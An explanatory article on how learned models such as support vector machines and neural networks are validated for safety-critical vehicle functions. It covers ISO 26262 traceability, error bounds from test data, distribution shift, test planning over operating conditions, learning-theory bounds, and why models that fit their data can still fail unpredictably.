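# Support vector machines and neural networks in safety-critical vehicle control: how learned behaviour is validated

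## What do learned models do in a vehicle, and what does it mean to validate one?

Safety-critical vehicle control covers the functions of a car or truck that can injure someone when they fail, such as braking, steering, firing an airbag or detecting a person in the road. Engineers used to write all of these functions as rules, but for some they now use a learned model, whose parameters come from fitting it to example data. Validating such a model means collecting evidence that it will work safely on real roads, including on inputs that nobody recorded beforehand.

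Some learned models are classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, an airbag unit classifies a burst of accelerometer readings as "fire" or "do not fire". Others are controllers, which turn the measured state of the vehicle into a command, such as a steering angle computed from the car's position in its lane. Support vector machines (SVMs) and neural networks can do either job, but they store the results of training in very different forms, which affects how they are checked.

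### The support vector machine

*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) gave the SVM its modern form. Each training example is a point in space, with one coordinate per measurement and a label y of +1 (say, "pedestrian") or −1 ("no pedestrian"). If one flat surface can separate the two classes, usually many can. The SVM is the one furthest from the nearest examples on both sides. The gap around it is the margin, and the examples at the edge of the gap are the support vectors. Moving any other example slightly does not change the surface.

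A new input x gets its class from this decision function:

f(x) = sign( Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b )

The sum runs over the support vectors xᵢ, each with a label yᵢ and a positive weight αᵢ learned in training. The kernel K scores how similar two inputs are, and the offset b shifts the boundary towards one class or the other. The formula amounts to a weighted vote among stored examples, in which those most similar to x count most.

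With an ordinary dot product as the kernel, the boundary is flat. A common choice for curved boundaries is the Gaussian kernel:

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. γ controls how quickly it falls. With γ = 1, its value is about 0.37 for two points at distance 1 and about 0.0001 at distance 3.

scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, a manual page for a widely used Python library, includes a toy example that can be worked by hand. It has two training examples, a negative one at (0, 0) and a positive one at (1, 1), and both are support vectors. By symmetry their weights are equal and the offset is zero. With γ = 1, the point (2, 2) has a similarity of exp(−2), about 0.135, to the positive example and exp(−8), about 0.0003, to the negative one, so it is classified as positive. The point (5, 5) resembles neither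 training example, since its similarity to the nearer one is only about 10⁻¹⁴. It is still classified as positive, because the classifier uses only the sign of the score and discards its size.

Training an SVM means solving one optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ζᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 − ζᵢ and ζᵢ ≥ 0

Here φ is the mapping into a higher-dimensional space that the kernel implies, and w sets the direction of the separating surface in that space. A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so ζᵢ measures how far example i falls on the wrong side of its edge of the margin, and C sets how heavily this is penalised. A low C gives a smooth boundary that tolerates some training errors, while a high C bends the boundary to classify every training example correctly. The engineer has to choose C and γ, usually by trying a grid of values.

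Training a support vector machine means solving a quadratic programme, and Cortes and Vapnik showed that the solution is unique. Two teams that start from the same data and settings should therefore get the same classifier, apart from rounding. However, training is slow on large datasets. According to scikit-learn, the training time of its standard solver grows between the square and the cube of the number of examples, so ten times the data takes a hundred to a thousand times as long. This hardly matters for a few thousand crash recordings, but it does for millions of camera frames.

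### The neural network

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer except, usually, the last. With two layers and the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, the whole model is:

h = ReLU(W₁x + c₁)

g(x) = W₂h + c₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are lists of offsets. The first line computes intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and the second line combines them into the output. In a controller, g(x) can be the steering angle. A classifier has one output per class and selects the class with the largest output. A network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 5,101 parameters. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports that a state-of-the-art network at the time may have hundreds of millions.

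Training starts from random weights. The network computes outputs for a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how wrong they are, for instance as the squared difference between the network's steering angle and a human driver's. Back-propagation, an algorithm from the mid-1980s, then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

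This procedure finds a low point of the loss, which may not be the lowest or the only one. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that training can therefore give different results on the same data, and that networks which behave alike can differ widely inside. They say this makes such models hard to debug and parts of an earlier safety assessment hard to reuse. A team that retrains its network every month can't assume that last month's evidence still applies.

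Although their formulas look different, both models can be described as two-layer networks, as Cortes and Vapnik did for the SVM's decision function. Each hidden unit in an SVM compares the input with one training example, which an engineer can retrieve and inspect, whereas the rows of W₁ in a neural network don't correspond to any recorded data.

### From pedestrian detectors to end-to-end driving

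In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published a way of finding pedestrians in images that other researchers copied for years. They divided an image window into small cells, added up the strength of the edges in each direction within each cell, and corrected the totals for local contrast. They then joined the totals into one long vector, which a linear SVM used to decide whether the window contained a person. Dalal and Triggs designed the edge measurements themselves, and the SVM learned only the boundary between vectors from windows with a person and vectors from windows without one.

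Designing features like these is slow, and neural networks made much of that work unnecessary. Borg and colleagues explain that deep networks, which have many layers, learn their features directly from the input data, where older methods used colour analysis, edge extraction, shape matching and texture analysis. By their account, the best image networks took about five years from 2010 to match human accuracy at classification.

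The safety literature reflects this shift. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) sorts published work by type of model and by where it was used. Dozens of the works it lists under safety-critical products concern neural networks, while none concern the family of models that includes SVMs. A count of papers can't rule out an SVM in a production car, but it does explain why most of the validation research concerns neural networks.

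*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, reproduces a typical architecture for an autonomous vehicle. The perception part has eight computer-vision components for different sensors and detection tasks. Their outputs go to modules that fuse the data and locate the vehicle on a map, and then to planning and control. Engineers may build planning and control with learned models, conventional methods or a mixture.

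An end-to-end system removes most of these divisions. In the early example that Salay and colleagues discuss, a single network produced steering commands directly from raw sensor data, with no separate lane detector or path planner. End-to-end driving is now a field with its own surveys, including *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026). Much of the recent work builds on models that process language as well as images, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers those that also output driving actions.

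### Verification, validation and the missing specification

Engineers use two words here that everyday speech treats as one. Verification checks that a system meets its stated specification, a precise statement of what outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Validation checks that the system, and the specification itself, serve the intended purpose in the real environment. Suppose a specification asks a detector to find upright adults within 50 metres in daylight. A detector could meet it perfectly and still miss a child crouching to pick up a ball. Verification would pass, and validation ought to fail, because the fault is in the specification. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean examples set aside for choosing settings such as C and γ. A good result there is a much smaller thing than validation in the safety sense.)

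Engineers develop and test ordinary vehicle software by an established routine, which is codified in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 and described step by step in Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). They first list hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely, and set a safety goal for each, in this case keeping a safe gap. They refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then hardware and software requirements. A software requirement might be to command braking if the gap falls below 1.5 seconds. A programmer writes a few lines of code that compare the gap with 1.5 seconds, and a tester checks that the brakes respond to a gap of 1.4 seconds but not to one of 1.6.

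A reviewer can inspect every link in that chain, starting from a line of code, finding the requirement it implements and the test that exercises it, and following the requirement up to the hazard. This property is called traceability, and the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, depends on it.

The same routine can't be completed for a pedestrian detector. The goal is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and the top-level requirement is to identify them in the camera image. The next refinement has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can do. Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules can only partly specify human categories of this sort, so examples are also needed. Salay and colleagues suggest, for example, the partial rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This is enough to discard some false alarms, but it doesn't help with identifying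 a person in a wheelchair or one carrying a mattress.

The training examples therefore have to define the correct behaviour. The National Academies describe them as the specification of a learned component, and add that this specification will always be incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Salay and Czarnecki are stricter and deny that a training set is an adequate substitute for a specification. Their reason seems right even if one calls the examples a specification. The rule about the 1.5-second gap determines the correct output for infinitely many inputs, whereas ten million labelled images determine it for only ten million. For inputs between the examples, one has to assume that the correct answer changes smoothly from one example to the next and that the model's answer does the same. Training also does not count as verification. It fits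 the model to the examples, so later agreement with them is nearly guaranteed and is weak evidence about anything else.

Reviewing a neural network's code does not show how the network will behave, because that behaviour is in the weights. The code multiplies tables of numbers and replaces negatives with zero, so a reviewer can confirm that every line is correct and still not know whether the car will recognise a cyclist. A standard check on ordinary software is to measure how much of the code the tests have executed, but this means little for a neural network because a single image runs practically all of the code. An SVM has the same problem, since its program is one loop over the support vectors. A reviewer can at least view the support vectors, but none of them corresponds to a requirement.

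Salay and Czarnecki went through the software verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends and counted those that remain usable when a specification is missing or when engineers can't interpret the implementation. They gave strongly recommended methods double weight.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
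| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians has neither, and the table doesn't cover that combination. A method that still works when both are missing must also work when only one is missing, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can remain. These are weighted counts of methods, and they don't measure how many dangerous faults each method would have caught. Still, they explain why so much of the effort on learned models goes into testing.

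Salay and colleagues observe that some traceability remains with learned components. Engineers can still trace "identify pedestrians" up to a hazard, and they can write requirements for the data (which ages, postures, lighting) and check the collected data against them. Traceability is lost at the boundary of the learned component, so it helps if that component is small. End-to-end networks are the bad case because the structure that would correspond to a lane detector or a planner emerges from training, if it emerges at all, and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. For that reason, Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use, though research has since moved towards it.

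### Operating conditions and edge cases

Developers validate a driving system only for its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they declare it is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a system for freeways only, in daytime and good weather. Limiting the domain greatly reduces what must be validated, provided that the vehicle can detect when it has left the domain. This often requires another learned component, such as a fog detector, which makes errors of its own.

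An edge case is a rare or unanticipated situation in which the system may fail, and it can occur inside the operational design domain. The designers of the freeway system know that its domain excludes snow, but they may have no training image of a sofa in the middle lane at noon in June, which is inside the domain. The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for environments where a system will meet novel objects even while operating within its domain. Rare cases cause trouble even when the designers anticipated them, because training keeps the average error low and tends to do so by allowing more mistakes on uncommon inputs.

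Engineers can gather evidence about a learned model in several ways. They can measure how often it errs on labelled examples held out of training. For some properties, they can prove mathematically that no input within a stated range produces an unacceptable output. They can also search automatically through simulated traffic situations for ones in which the vehicle fails, and drive it on real roads to measure its failure rate per mile or per hour. In operation, a runtime monitor checks the model and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or handing over control, when it detects a problem. Engineers then assemble the evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

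## What does a good score on held-out test data establish?

Engineers usually check a learned model first with a held-out test. Before training, they set aside part of the labelled data. They fit the model to the rest, run it on the part they set aside, and count the errors. The count supports a mathematical statement about future errors if the test examples are independent draws from the probability distribution that produced the training examples (the training distribution) and nobody has used the test examples to fit or choose the model.

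### The limit after a test without errors

Suppose the model is wrong on a fraction p of all inputs from this distribution. The chance that it gets n independent test examples right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a small p will often pass, so a clean result does not show that p is zero, but it does make a large p implausible. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

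(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The formula gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were higher than this limit, a test with no errors would happen less than one time in twenty. For 10,000 images without an error, the limit is 0.0003, or 0.03%. One error raises it to about 4.7/n, or 0.047%, and three errors raise it to about 7.8/n, or 0.078%.

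A small test can set only a very weak upper limit on the failure rate. In *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on image restoration for industrial inspection, one dataset left only 13 defect images for the final check. Even if all 13 had succeeded, the limit would have been 20.6%, above the 15% maximum that the method allowed.

### From errors per image to hazards per hour

A detector that processes 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour. At an error rate of 0.0003 per image, it makes about 11 errors an hour. For comparison, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) accepts one dangerous failure per ten million hours for the obstacle detector of a driverless freight train. If every wrong image were a dangerous failure, engineers would need about a trillion test images without an error to support that figure,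 or about 3,400 years of recording at 10 images a second.

This calculation is misleading, partly because consecutive images are nearly the same. A pedestrian who stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames, and a detector that misses her in the first will probably miss her in the second. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between errors within an encounter. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 645 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to about 333, one for each pedestrian, and the limit is 0.9%.

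Correlation between frames also makes a random split into training and test data unreliable. Near-copies of the same scene end up in both sets, so the model can score well by remembering what it saw in training. Engineers avoid this by keeping all frames from the same drive, place or day in one set. *SafeRestore* applies the same rule to its 399 factory images, which come from only 50 items.

The calculation also ignores that one wrong frame is rarely a hazard. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame but finds her in the next, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between the two and brakes a tenth of a second late. If it misses her for two seconds, or 20 frames, the car travels 28 metres. At an error rate of 0.0003 per frame, the chance of 20 misses in a row is below 10⁻⁷⁰ if the errors are independent. If they are fully correlated, so that all 20 frames are right or wrong together,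 the chance is 0.0003 per encounter. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use it alone to work out how often the car will fail to brake.

Gleirscher and colleagues therefore count events, assuming that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded camera data, twice a day. Each detection module has two channels, one using a neural network and one using conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently of the other, the module misses 0.16%. At two events a day, that is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ missed obstacles an hour, over a thousand times the target rate. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, about half the rate its inputs produce.) To reduce the rate, the researchers put three modules on the train and let it continue only if all three report a clear track. The calculated rate falls to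 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, well within the target.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the modules fail independently. If just 1% of a module's misses were shared by the other two, the rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, 13 times the target. To check that two channels are independent, the paper proposes recording which pixels each one relied on and testing statistically whether the two records are related. This check looks weak, because both channels could miss a person in a dark coat at dusk even if they relied on different pixels. The paper also notes that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, which do not include failures to recognise an obstacle.

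### Four ways to lose the guarantee

**Repeated use of one test set.** The 3/n limit applies to one finished model. Suppose a team runs k models on the same test set and keeps one that made no errors. A bad model passes with a chance of about e^(−pn), so the chance that at least one bad model passes is at most k times that. Setting this to 5% gives a new limit:

p ≈ (ln k + 3)/n

For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, the limit is 0.1%, about three times the original, if the team finalized all the models before the first test.

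The limit gets much worse if the team uses each score to design the next model, because information about the test set leaks into the design. Each score is an error count between 0 and 10,000, so after 19 scores, the twentieth model could be any of up to 10,001¹⁹ possibilities. The natural logarithm of that number is about 175, so the limit after a twentieth test with no errors is about 1.8%, some sixty times the original. This is a worst case, which real teams are unlikely to reach. The team can avoid most of the increase if a separate test office reports only "pass" (no errors) or "fail", and development stops at the first pass. Every earlier answer must then have been "fail", so only 20 models are possible and the limit is 0.06%.

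**Label errors.** A test program counts disagreements between the model and labels made by people. According to the National Academies, annotators usually err by leaving out the box around an object, putting it in the wrong place or assigning the wrong class. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a test on 10,000 images with no disagreements supports an error limit of about 1.03%, because the model may have agreed with every wrong label. This can happen when the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, annotators who tend to overlook pedestrians in dark clothing will do so in both the training and test data, so the model learns to ignore these pedestrians and the test counts no error. Teams often ask a second annotator to review the images on which the model and label disagree. This corrects some labels, but it can't find a pedestrian whom both the model and the first annotator missed.

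**Distribution shift.** The limit applies only to inputs from the distribution that produced the test set, and a model can behave quite differently on other inputs. The National Academies describe three sources of shift. The vehicle may enter a part of its operational design domain that the training data covered poorly, the training data may come from a simulator, or situations that were rare in training may become common. The third can also occur when a hospital uses an imaging system trained on another hospital's patients.

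De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, tested models that predict lane changes on two public datasets of highway driving, highD and NGSIM. He first trained a classifier to tell which dataset a recording came from. It was right more than 90% of the time, but did no better than chance at separating two parts of the same dataset. The lane-change models performed best on data from the source they were trained on, and changing the source cut their accuracy by up to 70%. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this, since it draws on the same source as the training data. Before deployment, a team can use a classifier like De Candido's to detect such a shift with little effort, although it needs samples from the new environment.

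**Rare groups inside an average.** Imagine a test set of 10,000 pedestrians that includes 20 wheelchair users. A detector that misses all 20 and finds everyone else scores 99.8%. Even if it finds all 20, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). Because training favours common inputs, the National Academies recommend a separate error rate for each traffic scenario, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm.

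Measuring a separate error rate for each group takes much more data. Showing that one group's error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 test examples with no errors, so 50 groups need 150,000. Each of the 50 limits still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a few probably are. To be 95% confident in all 50 at once, the team can allow each limit only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which replaces the 3 in 3/n with 6.9 and raises the total to about 345,000 examples.

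### Planning test data against the operating conditions

The groups should come from the operational design domain. Engineers list the conditions that matter and the values each can take, then form every combination of those values. Five kinds of weather, four of lighting, six of road and eight of road user give 960 combinations. The engineers then count the test images in each combination. If there are none for, say, a cyclist on a rural road in fog at night, someone has to record, stage or simulate that scene. Filling every combination with 3,000 images would take almost 2.9 million images.

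Software testers can use fewer tests by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. In this example, about 50 scenes are enough to include every pair, such as fog with night or fog with cyclists. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects that the results of such a test have no statistical meaning, because the selection ignores how often each situation occurs. His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Neither tester made a mistake, and both could have found this figure by weighting their results to match the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany.

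This objection is correct for error rates, but a purely representative sample can miss rare cases. For example, 10,000 randomly chosen scenes may contain no cyclist in fog. Engineers can cover rare cases and still estimate the overall error rate by testing each combination enough to measure its own error rate, then adding up those rates, each weighted by how often the combination occurs.

The frequencies are hard to get, so Wiesbrock asks engineers for simple ones, such as the share of days with snow, and for rules that connect them, such as that warm days are more common in summer. An algorithm then computes a probability for every combination. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation. The final error rate can depend heavily on these inputs. A combination with an error rate of 5% adds 0.005% to the total if it makes up one scene in a thousand, but 0.05% if it makes up one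 in a hundred. The second figure alone exceeds the 0.03% limit from an error-free test on 10,000 images.

The National Academies want a separate team to collect the test data and write its own requirements for them. If the two teams independently arrive at similar lists of conditions, the lists are more credible. But the count reveals gaps only among the listed conditions, and neither team is likely to list a rare hazard such as a sofa in the middle lane.

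### A test plan for an obstacle detector

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what a statistical test of the freight-train detector would require. They expect the network to miss about 4% of obstacles, which they consider typical of well-trained image networks, and rely on the redundant modules to make up for it. The test therefore has to pin down an error rate, and a clean result is out of the question. For an observed error rate p̂, the margin to add on the unsafe side is:

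e ≈ z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) + 1/(2n)

Here z sets the confidence level, and z = 3.09 corresponds to 99.9%. With p̂ = 0.04, keeping the margin of error within 0.1 percentage points requires 367,702 independent obstacle images.

They regard the independence of the images as the crucial problem. They argue that a network may group images in ways that mean nothing to a person, so a tester who picks varied obstacles may keep testing the same part of the network. Images drawn at random from real operation would be independent however the network grouped them, but there was no public dataset of real railway obstacles to draw from.

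Their alternative uses the network's internal workings. They divide the possible images into classes so that any image can change gradually into another in its class without changing the network's output. Testers then draw random images until they have seen every known class, which is the same problem as collecting a full set of coupons. For a trial calculation, they assumed 10 types of obstacle with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. They assumed three classes of missed obstacles for each combination, or 165 in total, and another 165 classes of false alarms. They set the rates of misses and false alarms at 2% each.

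Under these assumptions, it takes 52,617 images on average to include every class. In simulated draws, 90,000 were always enough, so each batch contained 90,000 images. Five batches, or 450,000 images, gave an average miss rate of 2.0% and a 99.9% upper limit of about 2.1%.

Peleska and colleagues make clear that all of these inputs are invented, so the result shows how many images such a test needs but is not evidence about any real detector. The test needs about as many images as plain counting, and the tester also learns which classes of images it has covered. It can still miss a class that nobody has seen. Peleska and colleagues estimate how common such a class could be by simulating rarer and rarer classes until one fails to appear in a batch, and the 3/n rule gives a similar answer by hand. If the images reflect what trains meet, an obstacle type that occurs once in 150,000 encounters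 has a 5% chance of being absent from all 450,000 images. At two encounters per train per day, a fleet of 1,000 trains would meet it about five times a year.

### What learning theory adds

Learning theory can bound a model's error from the training data alone, without a held-out test. For SVMs the argument is short. Remove one training example and train again. If the example was not a support vector, the boundary stays where it was, and the removed example is still on the correct side. Only support vectors can therefore produce errors when an engineer repeats this for every example in turn. The fraction of errors in this procedure is, on average, the error rate of an SVM trained on one example fewer. Cortes and Vapnik give the resulting bound:

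expected error rate ≤ expected number of support vectors / number of training examples

For an SVM with 500 support vectors among 10,000 training examples, the bound on the error rate is about 5%. The true error may be far lower, since many support vectors would still be classified correctly if they were left out of training. A held-out test of 10,000 examples with no errors gives a much tighter bound of 0.03%. The support-vector bound applies to the average error over many possible training sets, so a particular SVM can do worse. Near-copies of the same frame make the ratio of support vectors to examples misleadingly low, because they add examples but may add few support vectors.

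Classical bounds for neural networks apply the test-set argument for k models to the training data, counting every network that training could have produced as one of the k models. The small network from the previous section has 5,101 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, there are 2^(32 × 5,101) possible networks, a number whose natural logarithm is about 113,000. With 10,000 training examples and no training errors, the formula (ln k + 3)/n gives an upper bound of 11.3, or 1,130%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take over 11 million examples. A more refined approach replaces the number of networks with their VC dimension, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. For large networks, this also tends to exceed the number of training examples, which makes the bound useless again.

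PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting networks that training was never likely to produce. Before seeing the training data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P over the weights. Training yields a second distribution Q, concentrated on weights that work well. A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q has moved from P. If networks drawn from Q make no training errors, then with 95% confidence:

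error rate ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/0.05))/n

For n = 10,000, the logarithm is 8.3, and a divergence of 500 would give a bound of about 5%, regardless of how many parameters the network has. If P spreads its probability evenly over all k networks and Q puts all its probability on one, the divergence is ln k, and the bound reduces to the useless classical result. The gain therefore depends on choosing a good P and finding a wide region of weights that all work.

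In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed such bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. For images of handwritten digits, their bounds were well below 100% but several times the error on test images. Later researchers reached a few per cent on digits, mainly by using part of the training data to choose P, but bounds for harder image tasks have stayed much looser. The standard bound applies to a network that draws new weights from Q for every input. A car normally runs one fixed set of weights, so an engineer needs a further argument to apply the bound to it. Like the bound for SVMs, this bound also requires independent examples from the distribution that the vehicle will meet.

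## Why can a model that fits its data still surprise its designers?

A model that makes no errors on its test set can still fail on the road, often on an input that nobody had thought of. The argument that engineers can never completely predict such failures has five premises:

1. The training data cover almost none of the possible inputs.
2. Many functions fit the data equally well and disagree elsewhere.
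3. Training picks one of these functions for reasons unrelated to safety.
4. Nobody can check the chosen function on every input.
5. Roads produce situations that nobody listed.

Even if the data don't determine part of the model's behaviour and training sets it arbitrarily, engineers might still avoid surprises by inspecting the whole finished function or by keeping the vehicle away from inputs they haven't inspected. The last two premises rule out both options. Evidence supports all five premises, but some are true only in a weaker form than stated.

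### How much of the input space do the data cover?

Suppose an engineer describes each traffic scene with 20 features, such as the car's speed, the amount of rain and the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and divides each feature into 10 levels. This gives 10²⁰ combinations. A billion training examples can cover at most one in 10¹¹ of them.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. By the usual criterion, a model given such inputs is extrapolating, although engineers often hope it will only have to interpolate. The reason, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that high-dimensional shapes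 have most of their volume near the boundary. A border one-twentieth as wide as the side length takes up 19% of the area of a square, but 99.997% of the volume of a 100-dimensional cube.

Lying outside the convex hull of the training data can't be enough to cause an error, because networks correctly classify most test images even though these images lie outside it. Balestriero and colleagues question whether the hull has much to do with how well a model generalises, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited".

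The grid has a similar weakness, because most of its combinations, such as heavy snow at 35 °C, never occur. If six independent factors are enough to describe real scenes, there are only a million combinations, and a billion examples would put a thousand in each on average. This is the best objection to the first premise, and it explains why learned models work at all. But nobody knows which six factors would be enough, and real data are spread very unevenly. A fleet may record millions of scenes on dry motorways and never record a cyclist in fog on a bridge. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that the data cover common scenes well but barely cover rare ones.

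### Two classifiers that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere

A support vector machine with one input is enough to show how models can fit the same data and still differ. It has a positive support vector at 0 and a negative one at 2, each with a weight of 1, and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1:

f(x) = sign( exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²) + b )

With only these two examples, training would give an offset b near zero. Real training sets are rarely this symmetrical, so b is usually not zero. The table compares the scores for b = +0.1 and b = −0.1.

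| Input x | Score with b = +0.1 | Score with b = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0 (positive example) | +1.08 | +0.88 |
| 2 (negative example) | −0.88 | −1.08 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| 4 | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Both classifiers label the two training examples correctly. With b = +0.1, the output is negative at 3, as expected near a negative example, but positive everywhere beyond about 3.52. At 4, the negative example is still the nearest, but its similarity to the input has fallen to 0.018. This is less than the offset, so the offset determines the class. With b = −0.1, every distant input is classified as negative instead.

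*Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) proves that, with a Gaussian kernel, the region an SVM classifies as positive is bounded if and only if the offset b is negative. If "positive" means "pedestrian", a negative offset makes the SVM classify any input far enough from its training examples as "no pedestrian". Training sets the offset to fit those examples, none of which is close to such inputs.

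A classifier network with ReLU units normally becomes more confident as its input moves far from the data. Such a network usually converts its outputs into confidences that add up to 100%. With two classes, the confidence in the winning class is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two outputs. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there, after which the gap normally grows in proportion to distance. If d is half the distance, the confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

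In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, under a mild condition that ordinary networks should meet. They also proved that a network of Gaussian kernels gives all classes nearly equal confidence far from the data. To test the result for ReLU networks, they multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median factor was only 1.5.

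A camera can't produce arbitrarily large inputs, because pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Within the permitted range, a network that had learned to read house numbers was still 73% confident on average when they gave it photographs of animals and vehicles. They then added noise images to the training and penalised confident answers on them. For a network that classifies small photographs, this reduced the average confidence on noise from 83% to 10% without raising the test error. Its average confidence on photographs of unfamiliar kinds of object fell only from 76% to 74%, and a car is much more likely to meet such objects than random noise.

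Two later results suggest that a network's behaviour far from its training data can be less erratic. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), as inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's predictions often converge on a constant, which is roughly the best guess it could make without any input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can stop the confidence in the original classes from growing without limit. But a predictable answer may still be dangerous. If 99% of the training windows contain no person, the best guess without an image is "no person", and the network may give that answer even when someone is there.

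Neither result helps with inputs between the training examples. The two SVMs also disagree for inputs from about 0.93 to 1.07, halfway between the examples. They agree at x = 3, which is at least as far from an example as x = 1, so measuring distance from the data would not detect the disagreement.

### How training chooses among models that fit

Training lowers the error on the examples, so it can produce either of two models with the same error, even if one is less safe. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices.

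The 50 networks averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. Any two networks gave different answers, on average, for 16% of the ordinary photographs and for 51% of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions.

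In the ImageNet experiment, the training data did not determine how a network should handle pixelation, so the result depended on the random seed. If the data had been misleading instead, all 50 networks should have failed in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues describe a fault of that kind in a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the data, so using them could help any model classify that data accurately.

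Unlike neural network training, SVM training does not depend on chance, because the training problem has a unique solution for given data and settings. This makes the result reproducible, which is useful for an audit, but the result can still be wrong. The solution is the best trade-off between a wide margin and few training errors, a geometric criterion that does not take safety into account. Two teams that choose different values of the kernel parameter γ and the error penalty C can also get SVMs that have equal test scores but disagree on unusual inputs.

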